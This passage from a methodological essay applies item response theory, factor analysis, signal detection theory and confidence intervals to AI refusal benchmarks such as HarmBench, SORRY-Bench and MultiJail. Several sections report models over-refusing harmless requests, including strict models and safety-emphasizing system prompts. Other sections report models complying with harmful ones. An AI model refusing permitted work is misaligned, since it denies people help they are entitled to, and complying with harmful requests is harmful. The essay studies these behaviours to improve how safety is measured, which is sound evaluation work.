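| Ability | Easy list: passes | Easy list: SE | Harder list: passes | Harder list: SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 0.39 | 67% | 0.21 |
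| 1 | 97% | 0.62 | 85% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 99% | 1.01 | 94% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 1.65 | 98% | 0.65 |

For a model with an ability of 2, the easy list gives a plausible range of about 0 to 4, from an average model to one far safer than any in the table. The harder list has the same number of items but measures this model's ability more than twice as precisely.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates still distinguish models whose raw scores are all close to the maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of their 77 models score above 0.95, but the estimated abilities of these models range from 1.19 to 6.06. They note that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ in ability by nearly five units.

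Their formulas allow a rough check of how precise the highest estimates are. They use a prior that pulls each ability toward 0 with a force equal to the ability. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1 and the model at 6.06 failed one of 1,000 items. At the final estimate, the prior's pull must equal the number of failures the curve predicts minus the one observed, so the curve predicts about 7.1 failures. An item's *P*(1 − *P*) cannot exceed its chance of failure, so the items provide at most 7.1 units of information, and the prior adds 1. The standard error is therefore at least 1/√8.1, or 0.35. If every discrimination were 2, it would be at least 0.24.

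When two models' ability estimates each have a standard error of 0.35, the estimates must differ by about one unit before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The models at the two ends of the range differ by well over one unit, but their raw scores already separate them without IRT, since 0.957 and 0.999 on 1,000 items mean 43 failures and 1. Between the ends, neighboring models are 0.07 units apart on average, which is too close for ability estimates to determine their order. The claim therefore holds for large differences, but not for the fine ranking that scores on a saturated list no longer provide.

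Part of the wide spread comes from the shape of the scale. With a discrimination of 1, moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of passing takes 2.3 units of ability, the same distance as moving from 50% to 91%. On a 1,000-item list, the first move means only nine fewer failures. Ability estimates can also differ between two models with equal raw scores, because failures on items with higher discrimination count more. But when only a few models fail an item, the estimate of its discrimination is little better than a guess.

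A developer who wants to rank the safest models needs harder requests, because more requests of the same kind add very little. Saturation also depends on which models are tested. Stewart and colleagues note that a saturated set may still measure weaker models well, and in Spagliardi and colleagues' data no model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024. An item that every current model passes doesn't help rank them, but it can stay on a list as a minimum requirement, since a new model that fails it has a problem worth investigating.

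### Why a refusal item is difficult

A request on a refusal list has high difficulty when most models receive a failing verdict on it. Unlike in arithmetic, where a difficult question usually takes more skill, this can happen for several reasons. The harm may be so subtle that most models fail to detect it. Most people would want this to be the reason, because passing difficult requests would then be evidence of robust refusals.

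The request may instead be ambiguous, or not harmful at all. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 underlying requests in MultiJail, a multilingual list presented as entirely adversarial. The model rated 45 (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Models that sensibly answer that question fail the item, which makes it look difficult.

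The judge also affects the difficulty estimate. A judge that misses some harmful responses makes an item look easier than it is, and one that counts any discussion of a topic as compliance makes it look harder. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a floor to the 2PL improved AIC on only one of their eight benchmarks, HarmBench. They suggest that its judge may be lenient on some items, giving even unsafe models a chance of passing. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because BIC did not favor the floor and incoherent responses from weak models could produce the same pattern.

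Finally, a model may pass because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. Stewart and colleagues make this point about HarmBench's copyright items, because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it in training. Such an item can be easy to pass for a small model that has memorized little and difficult for a large one that has memorized a lot, even if both are equally willing to comply.

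Zhang and colleagues show how an evaluator can take some of these causes apart. They sent MultiJail's requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, with ten responses for each request in each language, and extended the 2PL:

$$P = \sigma\big(a\,[(\theta + \delta) - (b + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

The difficulty now has three parts: *b*, the request's difficulty in English; γ, the extra difficulty of a language in general; and τ, the extra difficulty that remains for that request in that language. A separate term, δ, allows a model to be safer or less safe in a given language than in English.

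A large τ marks a request that behaves unexpectedly in one language. Six of the 50 most extreme cases had severe translation errors, compared with about two expected by chance. One request about stealing a car had been translated as a request about warming one up. Native speakers also reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Disagreement between judges explained very little, with a correlation of about 0.10.

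The researchers also considered whether some safe responses came from models that had not understood the request. In xAI's Grok family, where this looked most likely, the rate was 2.2%, too low to change the results much. This check covers whether a model understood the language, but not whether it had the technical knowledge to help.

Someone maintaining an English-only list cannot separate the causes this way, but can learn a lot about them by reading a few failures from high-ability models on each of the most difficult items. If the responses contain real help, the item is probably difficult for the intended reason. If they are careful partial answers, the judge's instructions need attention. If they are sensible answers to an innocent question, the item does not belong on the list.

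### Items with the wrong label

The models that do best on other items fail item 4 in the opening table, so an auditor would want to find items like it automatically. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) calculated the range in which various item statistics should fall if a benchmark measures a single ability, then sent items outside that range to experts. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real problems.

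Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the ceiling in the 4PL. For each item, they fitted one curve with the ceiling fixed at 1 and another with it fixed at 0. The first can describe an item that abler models are more likely to get right. The second can only fall as ability rises. They then compared how well the two curves explained the responses:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{ceiling} = 0) - \ell(\text{ceiling} = 1)$$

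Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit. A positive difference means that more capable models tend to disagree with the official answer, so the answer may be wrong. The method does not flag items that are merely hard, because their curves still rise, though only at higher ability.

They applied this method to 114 models and about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear right answer, 95% had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, so the 95% figure partly measures agreement among strong models. A much simpler method ranks items by the correlation between passing the item and the average score on the others. It matched the full method on the top 100 items, where 98% had wrong labels, but fell behind on the top 200, with 88%.

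Calculating the simple correlations first also keeps developers from overlooking reversed items in a refusal list. Both of the 2026 calibrations used priors that allow only positive discriminations. Such a fit gives a reversed item like item 4 a discrimination near zero, so a developer might drop it as uninformative without noticing that it is reversed.

"Ability" means something different on a refusal list than on the benchmarks in Land and Bikel's study, which ask models to choose between answers. A very strict model refuses harmful and harmless requests alike, so it gets a high ability and also passes any harmless items included by mistake. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that only look harmful. A harmless request can therefore look like a good item, with positive or even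 high discrimination. The method is unlikely to catch such a request, and a panel of people reading the requests would do better.

Land and Bikel's method should work better on items that the most able models fail for some special reason. A judge would produce this pattern if it marked safe completions as harmful and only the newest and safest models gave those completions. A request that depends on knowledge only the strongest models have would also produce it. Land and Bikel warn that a flagged item should be reviewed, but that the flag does not show its label is wrong. On a graduate-level science test, their method flagged six questions with presumably correct answers, apparently because strong models had made the same tempting mistake.

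### Small and related groups of models

The simplest objection to using IRT here is that there are too few test-takers for the number of items. Exam boards can calibrate questions on thousands of students, but 192 language models is a large group in this field. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried the 4PL, which fitted the data worse than the 3PL on several benchmarks. The 4PL can always match the 3PL's fit, so it can only do worse if the software fails to find the best parameter values. The software failed here because there were too many parameters and too few models.

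The number of models needed depends on the purpose. When Land and Bikel repeated their search for wrong labels with smaller groups, 97% of the top 100 flags were correct with 57 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. A few dozen varied models may be enough to find glaring faults, but the split-half results suggest that estimating discrimination precisely takes many more. On a saturated list, even a large group may not help, because so few models fail any given item.

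The number of models also overstates the independent evidence, because many of the models are related. Of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Qwen, Mistral, OpenAI and Google together account for 88. Models from one developer often share training data and methods. If the Qwen models all refuse a certain request because of something peculiar to their training, that one fact enters the calibration up to 36 times. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations are 16 base models, each run under up to four sampling settings.

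Random splits do not expose this problem, because siblings end up in both halves. The 68% of discrimination that AdvBench's top items kept may therefore be too optimistic for a model from a new developer. A better test leaves out a whole family, as Zhang and colleagues did. They measured how often their IRT model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen safe response than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. When they hid a random fifth of the data, the IRT model scored 0.939 and the best simple method scored 0.894. When they hid an entire family, the IRT model scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from a plain table of how often the other models had passed each request in each language.

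Their IRT model still had predictive value for an unfamiliar model family, but it no longer did better than simple averages. Land and Bikel reduced the problem in advance by choosing models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all had correlations below 0.8 with one another. This removes near-copies but not models that resemble each other less closely, and they acknowledge that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent test-takers.

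The most serious objection is that difficulty and discrimination describe the group of models tested as much as the request. Spagliardi and colleagues say that their parameters are specific to the models they tested, not intrinsic properties of the items. This seems to conflict with the main attraction of the Rasch model, that comparisons between test-takers do not depend on the items and vice versa, but that independence is conditional. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that abilities carry over between populations only if, among other conditions, the items fit the model and behave the same way in different groups.

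A new group of models can change the parameters in two ways, only one of which is serious. The less serious change is a shift in the scale's zero point. If next year's models are all safer and the analyst again sets the average ability to 0, every difficulty will fall by about the same amount. The analyst can undo this shift by including some of the old models in the new calibration.

The serious case is a change in the order of the items. If developers train the next generation of models to give safe completions, requests for dangerous technical detail might become easy for them. Vaguer requests might become hard, because the models would respond with general guidance that a strict judge would mark as a failure. Shifting the scale would not make the old and new difficulties match, and abilities calculated with the old ones would be wrong for the new models. To tell the two cases apart, an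 evaluator can calibrate the same items separately on older and newer models and plot one set of difficulties against the other. If the points lie along a line with a slope of 1, the old values remain usable after a shift. Items far from the line need a new calibration or a closer look at how the newer models respond to them.

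## Testing whether one score measures one thing

The statistical models in the previous section give each language model a single ability. This makes sense only if one underlying tendency explains the pattern of passes and failures across the list, a property called unidimensionality. Items can still differ in difficulty, but language models with the same ability can't have different strengths on different kinds of item.

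Suppose two models each pass 70 items on a list of 50 weapons requests and 50 fraud requests. If the list measured one thing, both models would mostly fail the hardest items, whatever the topic. If one model instead fails 30 fraud requests and the other fails 30 weapons requests, the list measures at least two things, and a buyer who sees only the total scores will miss the difference they would most want to know about.

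Stewart and colleagues tested HarmBench for this problem. They used HELM's scores for 81 models on 398 text items: 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests and 100 copyright requests. A response counted as a pass only if both of HELM's judges gave it full marks.

### Comparing eigenvalues with random data

The quickest check starts with the correlations between items, which show whether models that pass one item also tend to pass another. An analyst uses these correlations to calculate eigenvalues, each of which measures how much of the variation in the responses follows one shared pattern. For 398 items, the eigenvalues add up to 398. If a single tendency drives the responses, the first eigenvalue should be large and the others no larger than chance would produce.

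Chance can produce large eigenvalues when a table has many more items than models. With 81 models and 398 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue would still be about 10. Analysts therefore generate random tables of the same size and count only the eigenvalues that exceed the random ones, a procedure called parallel analysis. Stewart and colleagues also matched their random tables to the items' pass rates. Several HarmBench eigenvalues after the first exceeded the random ones, which is evidence that the items measure more than one tendency.

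Item difficulty can weaken this evidence by creating extra dimensions in pass-or-fail data. If 95% of models pass one item and 50% pass another, the correlation between the two cannot exceed 0.23, even when both measure the same thing. Two items that 95% of models pass can correlate perfectly. Easy items therefore tend to group together. Kasper and Ünlü (2013), in *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, describe how analysts can mistake such groups for separate attributes. Giving the random tables the same pass rates as the real data does not solve this, because the items in a random table have nothing in common.

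Eigenvalues are an even less certain guide to the number of dimensions. *Searching for G*, a reanalysis of a short reasoning test, reports between two and five dimensions for the same responses, depending on how the analysts ran the comparison. In simulations with 100 test-takers in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, versions of parallel analysis found the right number at least 95% of the time when items were closely tied to their dimensions, but at most 28% of the time when the ties were weak. Stewart and colleagues treat their eigenvalue result as a screening step and rely more on prediction.

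### Predicting hidden responses

Adding dimensions helps a statistical model fit the responses an analyst can see, but it improves predictions of hidden responses only if the extra patterns are real. Stewart and colleagues also included statistical models with several abilities in their log-loss test on hidden responses, described in the previous section. They ran the test on five random splits, and lower log loss is better.

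In their preferred statistical model, each language model has three abilities, one each for direct, contextual and copyright requests, and its result on an item depends only on its ability for that type of request. Another version has one ability for each of HarmBench's seven topics.

| Statistical model | Abilities | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability, Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Single ability, 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
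| Two abilities, no item types specified, 2PL | 2 | 0.287 |
| Direct, contextual and copyright, Rasch | 3 | 0.263 |
| Direct, contextual and copyright, 2PL | 3 | 0.258 |
| Seven topics, 2PL | 7 | 0.255 |

The three-ability 2PL did better than the best single-ability model in all five splits. A log-loss of 0.322 means that the actual outcome was given a probability of about 72%, on a geometric average, and 0.258 means about 77%. The table leaves out the single-ability 2PL because it probably had a fitting problem. The Rasch versions show a similar gap, so the conclusion does not depend on the omitted model.

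A single ability still accounts for most of what can be predicted. Predictions based only on the overall pass rate of 67% would have a log-loss of about 0.63. Using one ability and the properties of the items achieves roughly five-sixths of the improvement over this baseline that using three abilities does. The results are therefore consistent with a strong general tendency and some narrower ones.

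When Stewart and colleagues had the software find dimensions without the item types as input, log-loss stayed at about 0.28 whether they allowed two dimensions or ten, so the results do not show how many dimensions there are. They prefer three abilities to seven because three predict almost as well with fewer estimated quantities, but they do not claim that three is the true number.

The direct and contextual abilities correlate at 0.785, the contextual and copyright abilities at 0.603, and the direct and copyright abilities at 0.451. If abilities follow a bell curve, then in about 79% of pairs of models, the one that is stronger on direct requests is also stronger on contextual ones. For direct and copyright requests, the figure is 65%, compared with 50% by chance. In the seven-topic version, most pairs of topics other than copyright correlate at between 0.65 and 0.85. A model that resists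 requests about cybercrime therefore usually resists requests about misinformation too, but there are enough exceptions to reverse some close rankings.

The copyright items differ from the rest, probably because of the role of memorization. Stewart and colleagues therefore removed them and compared using a single ability with using separate abilities for direct and contextual requests. The log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two, a gap of 0.015, compared with 0.064 for the full list. So the copyright items account for most of the original gap, but two abilities still predicted better in all five splits.

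The splits all use the same 81 models, so their agreement shows only that the result does not depend on which responses were hidden. The result could differ for other models. Stewart and colleagues also say that the remaining gap does not establish two distinct attributes. For example, contextual items test whether a model can work with a long passage, and that skill might explain the gap without any difference in willingness to refuse.

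### Comparing developers item by item

If a list measures one tendency, two models with the same ability should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever built them. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when those chances differ. Two groups of models can differ in average score without any item showing DIF. In Stewart and colleagues' data, models available only through their developers passed 78% of items and openly downloadable ones passed 51%, but no item showed clear DIF between the two groups once models were matched on ability.

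They also compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11, the only developers with at least eight models each. They sorted the models into three ability bands and compared the two developers within each band. Suppose that 6 of 8 OpenAI models in one band pass an item, but only 1 of 4 Anthropic models does. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 9. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one ratio:

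$$\hat{\alpha}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

*A* and *B* are the numbers of OpenAI models in band *s* that pass and fail, *C* and *D* are the same counts for Anthropic models, and *N* is the total number of models in the band. A ratio of 1 means matched models from the two developers do equally well.

Among 398 items, some ratios will be far from 1 by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 tables with no difference between developers and set the cutoff so that only 5% of the tables had at least one item beyond it. In the real data, 13 items were beyond the cutoff when they matched models on overall ability, but only one was when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright ability. A second method, which does not divide ability into bands, gave 17 and 2 items respectively.

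Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, explain why matching test-takers on total score can cause fair items to be flagged as biased. Two test-takers can have the same total even though one is strong in the first domain and weak in the second, and the other is the reverse. Matching treats them as equals, so items from either domain seem to favor one of them unfairly. In the paper's simulations, matching on the total produced far too many false flags when the groups' abilities differed, while matching on both domain scores together kept the rate near the intended 5%.

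The drop from 13 flags to 1 is expected if the two developers' models have different strengths and the overall score mixes them. But matching within types can hide real differences. If Anthropic's models were stricter than OpenAI's on every copyright item, matching on copyright ability would compare only equally strict models, and the difference would disappear. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the developers' models behave alike.

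Some of their more detailed figures suggest that differences remain. Under a looser cutoff, which each item has a 5% chance of exceeding by luck, matching on overall ability flags 94 items and matching within types flags 50. Chance alone would flag about 20. The stricter test can also easily miss real differences because the groups are small. In Chen and Jin's simulations, even tests with groups of 250 test-takers detected a medium-sized difference in an item only about a fifth of the time. Finding only one flagged item in a comparison of 32 models is therefore weak evidence that the other items work the same way for both developers.

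Relatedness among the 81 models may also exaggerate the DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic and add dimensions that reflect one company's habits. The scores depend on HELM's two judges and on counting anything below full marks as a failure. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original judge or on another list, so their conclusions apply to HELM's version of HarmBench and to these models.

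### When separate lists agree

For each of 134 models with complete scores, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability on each of eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis to find a few shared factors that could account for the correlations between these abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. By comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across ten tests of general capability in 156 models. A single number therefore seems to describe a model's capability much better than its safety.

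| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and models pass by answering them. Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but hardly at all with truthfulness (0.01).

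The factor names fit the benchmarks only loosely. AdvBench helps define "contextual harm" even though its requests are blunt and have no context, and Do-Not-Answer, a list of harmful requests, is grouped with truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases (see the table's last column), so their factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same kind of judge would test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their names summarize the pattern and still need validation.

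They are also unsure about the third factor, because the criteria for choosing the number of factors disagreed. When they used individual items to predict the responses of models left out of the calibration, adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood by 14,718 units, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. They are confident that the suite measures at least two abilities.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89 in this study. This doesn't contradict Stewart and colleagues' finding that HarmBench itself has several dimensions, because the studies tested different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 HarmBench items, close to the 300 that remain without the copyright items, so they almost certainly excluded those items, which cause most of the separation between dimensions. Their main analysis also modeled each benchmark with a single ability, so it could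 not find several dimensions within a benchmark.

Even a perfect correlation between two lists would not show that either measures a single thing. Suppose that half of each list tests resistance to fraud requests and half tests resistance to weapons requests, and that the two kinds of resistance are unrelated across models. Both lists would contain the same mixture, so with enough items their scores would correlate almost perfectly. The correlation of 0.89 is evidence that HarmBench without copyright and SORRY-Bench rank models similarly, but not evidence of how many tendencies produce that ranking.

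### Recognizing harm and being reluctant to answer

Models with higher ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to have lower ability on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A high refusal rate can therefore come from recognizing harmful requests accurately or from a general reluctance to answer, and testing only harmful requests cannot show which.

Signal detection theory offers a way to do so. It treats each request as having some level of apparent harm, which is higher on average for harmful requests but overlaps with the level for harmless ones. The model refuses when the apparent harm exceeds a threshold. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused and *F* is the share of harmless requests refused, then

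$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 95% becomes 1.64. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the average apparent harm of the two kinds of request. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

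| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 30% | 2.2 | −0.56 |
| Model Y | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| Model Y with a lower threshold | 95% | 15% | 2.7 | −0.30 |

A list of harmful requests would rank X first, although Y is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If Y's developer lowered its refusal threshold until Y matched X on harmful requests, Y would refuse half as many harmless requests as X does. But Y currently complies with 15% of harmful requests, three times as many as X. If the claim is about severe misuse, X could still be the safer choice, because discriminability describes how good a trade-off the developer could achieve, not which one it chose.

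Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal and harmful compliance are almost uncorrelated across their 21 models (−0.03), which seems to contradict the strong trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. One weak model explains much of the difference. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Excluding Airavata, their published rates for that benchmark give a correlation of about −0.38. The many near-zero compliance rates mentioned earlier also weaken the correlation. Refusal rates alone are not enough because a model can, like Airavata, refuse often and still be poor at recognizing harm.

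Research on models' internal workings also supports the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate internal signal for each. Strengthening the harmfulness signal could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to make it refuse without changing whether it interpreted the instructions as harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, the harm signal appears in the middle layers and is shared across languages, while the change that produces a refusal comes later and is almost unrelated to that signal. This would help explain how a model can recognize harm in every language but refuse more often in some than in others.

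Some answers pass even though the model neither recognized the request as harmful nor held back from answering it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that small models gave and a judge had marked as not harmful. Only 40% were real refusals, while 51.5% either avoided the question because of language or were failed attempts to answer it. In larger models, refusals were the largest group in every language.

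### System prompts and the refusal threshold

A developer can make a model refuse more by changing its system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether this also helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, such as prompts that prioritize answering and prompts that prioritize refusing. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions with added instructions for uncertain cases. They tested ten open-weight models on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest, and three leading commercial models on much smaller samples.

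The prompts affected the threshold more than discriminability. The average threshold was 0.55 with prompts that prioritized answering and 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing, and all 13 models refused more readily with the second kind. Average discriminability stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across the eight families. More explicit prompts also lowered the threshold, from 0.51 to 0.36, without a statistically significant change in discriminability. Discriminability varied much more across models, from 0.98 to 4.08.

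For a model with a typical *d′* of 2.37, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise its refusal rate from 74% to 81% on harmful requests and from 4% to 7% on harmless ones. A developer who tested only harmful requests would see a seven-point improvement in safety but not the increase in refusals of harmless requests. The cautious system prompt that reduced unsafe responses on SimpleSafetyTests may also have caused such an increase. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that prompts emphasizing safety made models refuse more harmless requests on three over-refusal benchmarks.

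Gupta and Tanwisuth count everything except an outright refusal as a non-refusal, including clarifying questions and safe partial help. A model trained to give safe completions could therefore detect harm well and still get a low *d′*. They gave their judge only the responses, and its labels matched a human rater's in 69% of 105 cases. All their harmless requests came from XSTest, while two-thirds of the harmful ones came from HarmBench, so differences in style between the lists may have affected the estimates. Pairing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, as JailbreakBench does, would reduce this problem.

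The absolute figures for the commercial models are much less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest discriminability, at 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 3.14, while Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth at 2.88. Each of the three was tested on only 28 to 30 requests, and the 28 used to compare all 13 models included just eight harmful ones, which is too few to rank the models. The effect of prompts on the threshold is better supported, because it also appeared when Gupta and Tanwisuth analyzed only the ten models with full data.

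### Averages that cancel out

Evaluators sometimes average the scores from refusal and over-refusal tests to get one safety score. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones, while a model that answers everything would score 0% and 100%. Both would average 50%, although they behave in opposite ways.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of this cancellation. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and tested how well 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the resulting ranking of models. The rank correlation was 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing raised the score on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96. With an average of all eight benchmarks, the reversal raised the correlation for 25 randomly chosen items from 0.65 to 0.82. The reversal helped more than any method they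 tried for choosing better items.

However, the reversed average measures strictness, which is different from safety. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the three refusal benchmarks. The ordinary average cancels much of the effect of strictness and better reflects how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In the earlier example, X would average 82.5% and Y 90%, which ranks them in the same order as their discriminability. The ordinary average may take more items to estimate because less of the variation between models remains, but it can be closer to what a developer wants to know. Reporting the two refusal rates separately lets readers calculate either average.

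### When a mixed score is still useful

Under Kane's approach to validity, a refusal score that mixes several tendencies can still be useful if the evaluator defines the domain, sets the category weights in advance and uses the score only for a claim about average performance over that domain. A decathlon score similarly combines running, jumping and throwing. Because the rules specify the events and how many points each performance earns, the score is a sensible way to choose an all-round champion, though it would be a poor way to choose a sprinter.

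The components matter when someone uses the score for a narrower purpose. Suppose model P passes 90% of HarmBench's direct requests, 80% of its contextual ones and 40% of its copyright ones, while model Q passes 75%, 65% and 85%. Both would score 75% on HELM's 398 items. A publisher worried about copyright should prefer Q, and a company opening a general chatbot to the public should probably prefer P. The overall score, though accurate, would not help either of them choose.

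A mixed score is also a poor basis for shortening a list. Selecting items using a single ability favors whichever tendency dominates the list and may drop items that measure the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 items chosen for the truthfulness factor reproduced the TruthfulQA ranking with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation fell to 0.60 when they spread 25 items across all eight benchmarks.

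An evaluator with results for only two or three models cannot run a factor analysis, but can still report direct, contextual and copyright requests separately and add a set of harmless requests on matching topics. As with harm categories, the weighting can change which model wins only if different models lead on different components. In that case, the evaluator should say which components matter for the intended use before naming a winner.

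## How many requests a comparison needs

The number of requests an evaluator needs depends on the decision they have to make. Suppose model A refuses 90% of the requests in a domain, model B refuses 95%, and the two behave differently on 9% of requests. On a list of 50, B will refuse more than A about 83% of the time, which may be enough for someone who only has to pick one of them. Ruling out chance as the reason for B's lead takes about 280 requests. Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand requests takes about 3,000 requests with no failures.

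### The listed requests and the domain behind them

If a claim concerns only the requests on the list, the choice of requests adds no uncertainty. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) points out that the gap between two models on exactly those items is a fixed quantity. Apart from judge errors, only random variation in the responses can change the measured gap. This applies to a developer who wants to know whether an update broke any of 100 known cases.

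Most claims about refusal robustness cover more requests than those on the list. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". The same percentage can estimate either, but the margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy.

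Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of items and a part from random responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of items, *K* is the number of responses to each, *x* is the model's chance of refusing an item, and σ² is the variance of a single response to it. The model in the earlier example always refuses 80 of 100 items and refuses the other 20 half the time, so its refusal rate is 90%. The table gives the standard error for this model in percentage points.

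| Responses per item | For these 100 items | For the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |

Repeating the same requests can remove all the uncertainty about results on the list, but it can reduce the standard error for the whole domain by only a third. Reducing it further requires new requests. Curated lists are not random samples, so even the figures in the right-hand column are optimistic.

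### What 100 requests can show

With one response per item, the standard error for the domain is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A refusal rate of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 6 points, so it runs from roughly 84% to 96%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate.

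On short lists, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). With 100 items, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and 100 results are too few when nearly all of them are the same.

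Their simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, but refusal rates on blunt requests cluster near 100%, where the problem is worse. If a model's true refusal rate is 98%, there is a 13% chance that it refuses all 100 items. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate:

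$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The formula pulls the estimate toward 50% and never gives a width of zero.

| Refused out of 100 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 98 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

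Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to calculate standard errors. With thousands of items, this gives nearly the same answer as the approach Bowyer and colleagues recommend. For a list of 100 requests and a model that refuses nearly all of them, Bowyer and colleagues have the better case, and switching to their approach has no drawback. Some recent work on refusals, such as *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse selectively, reports only single figures without intervals.

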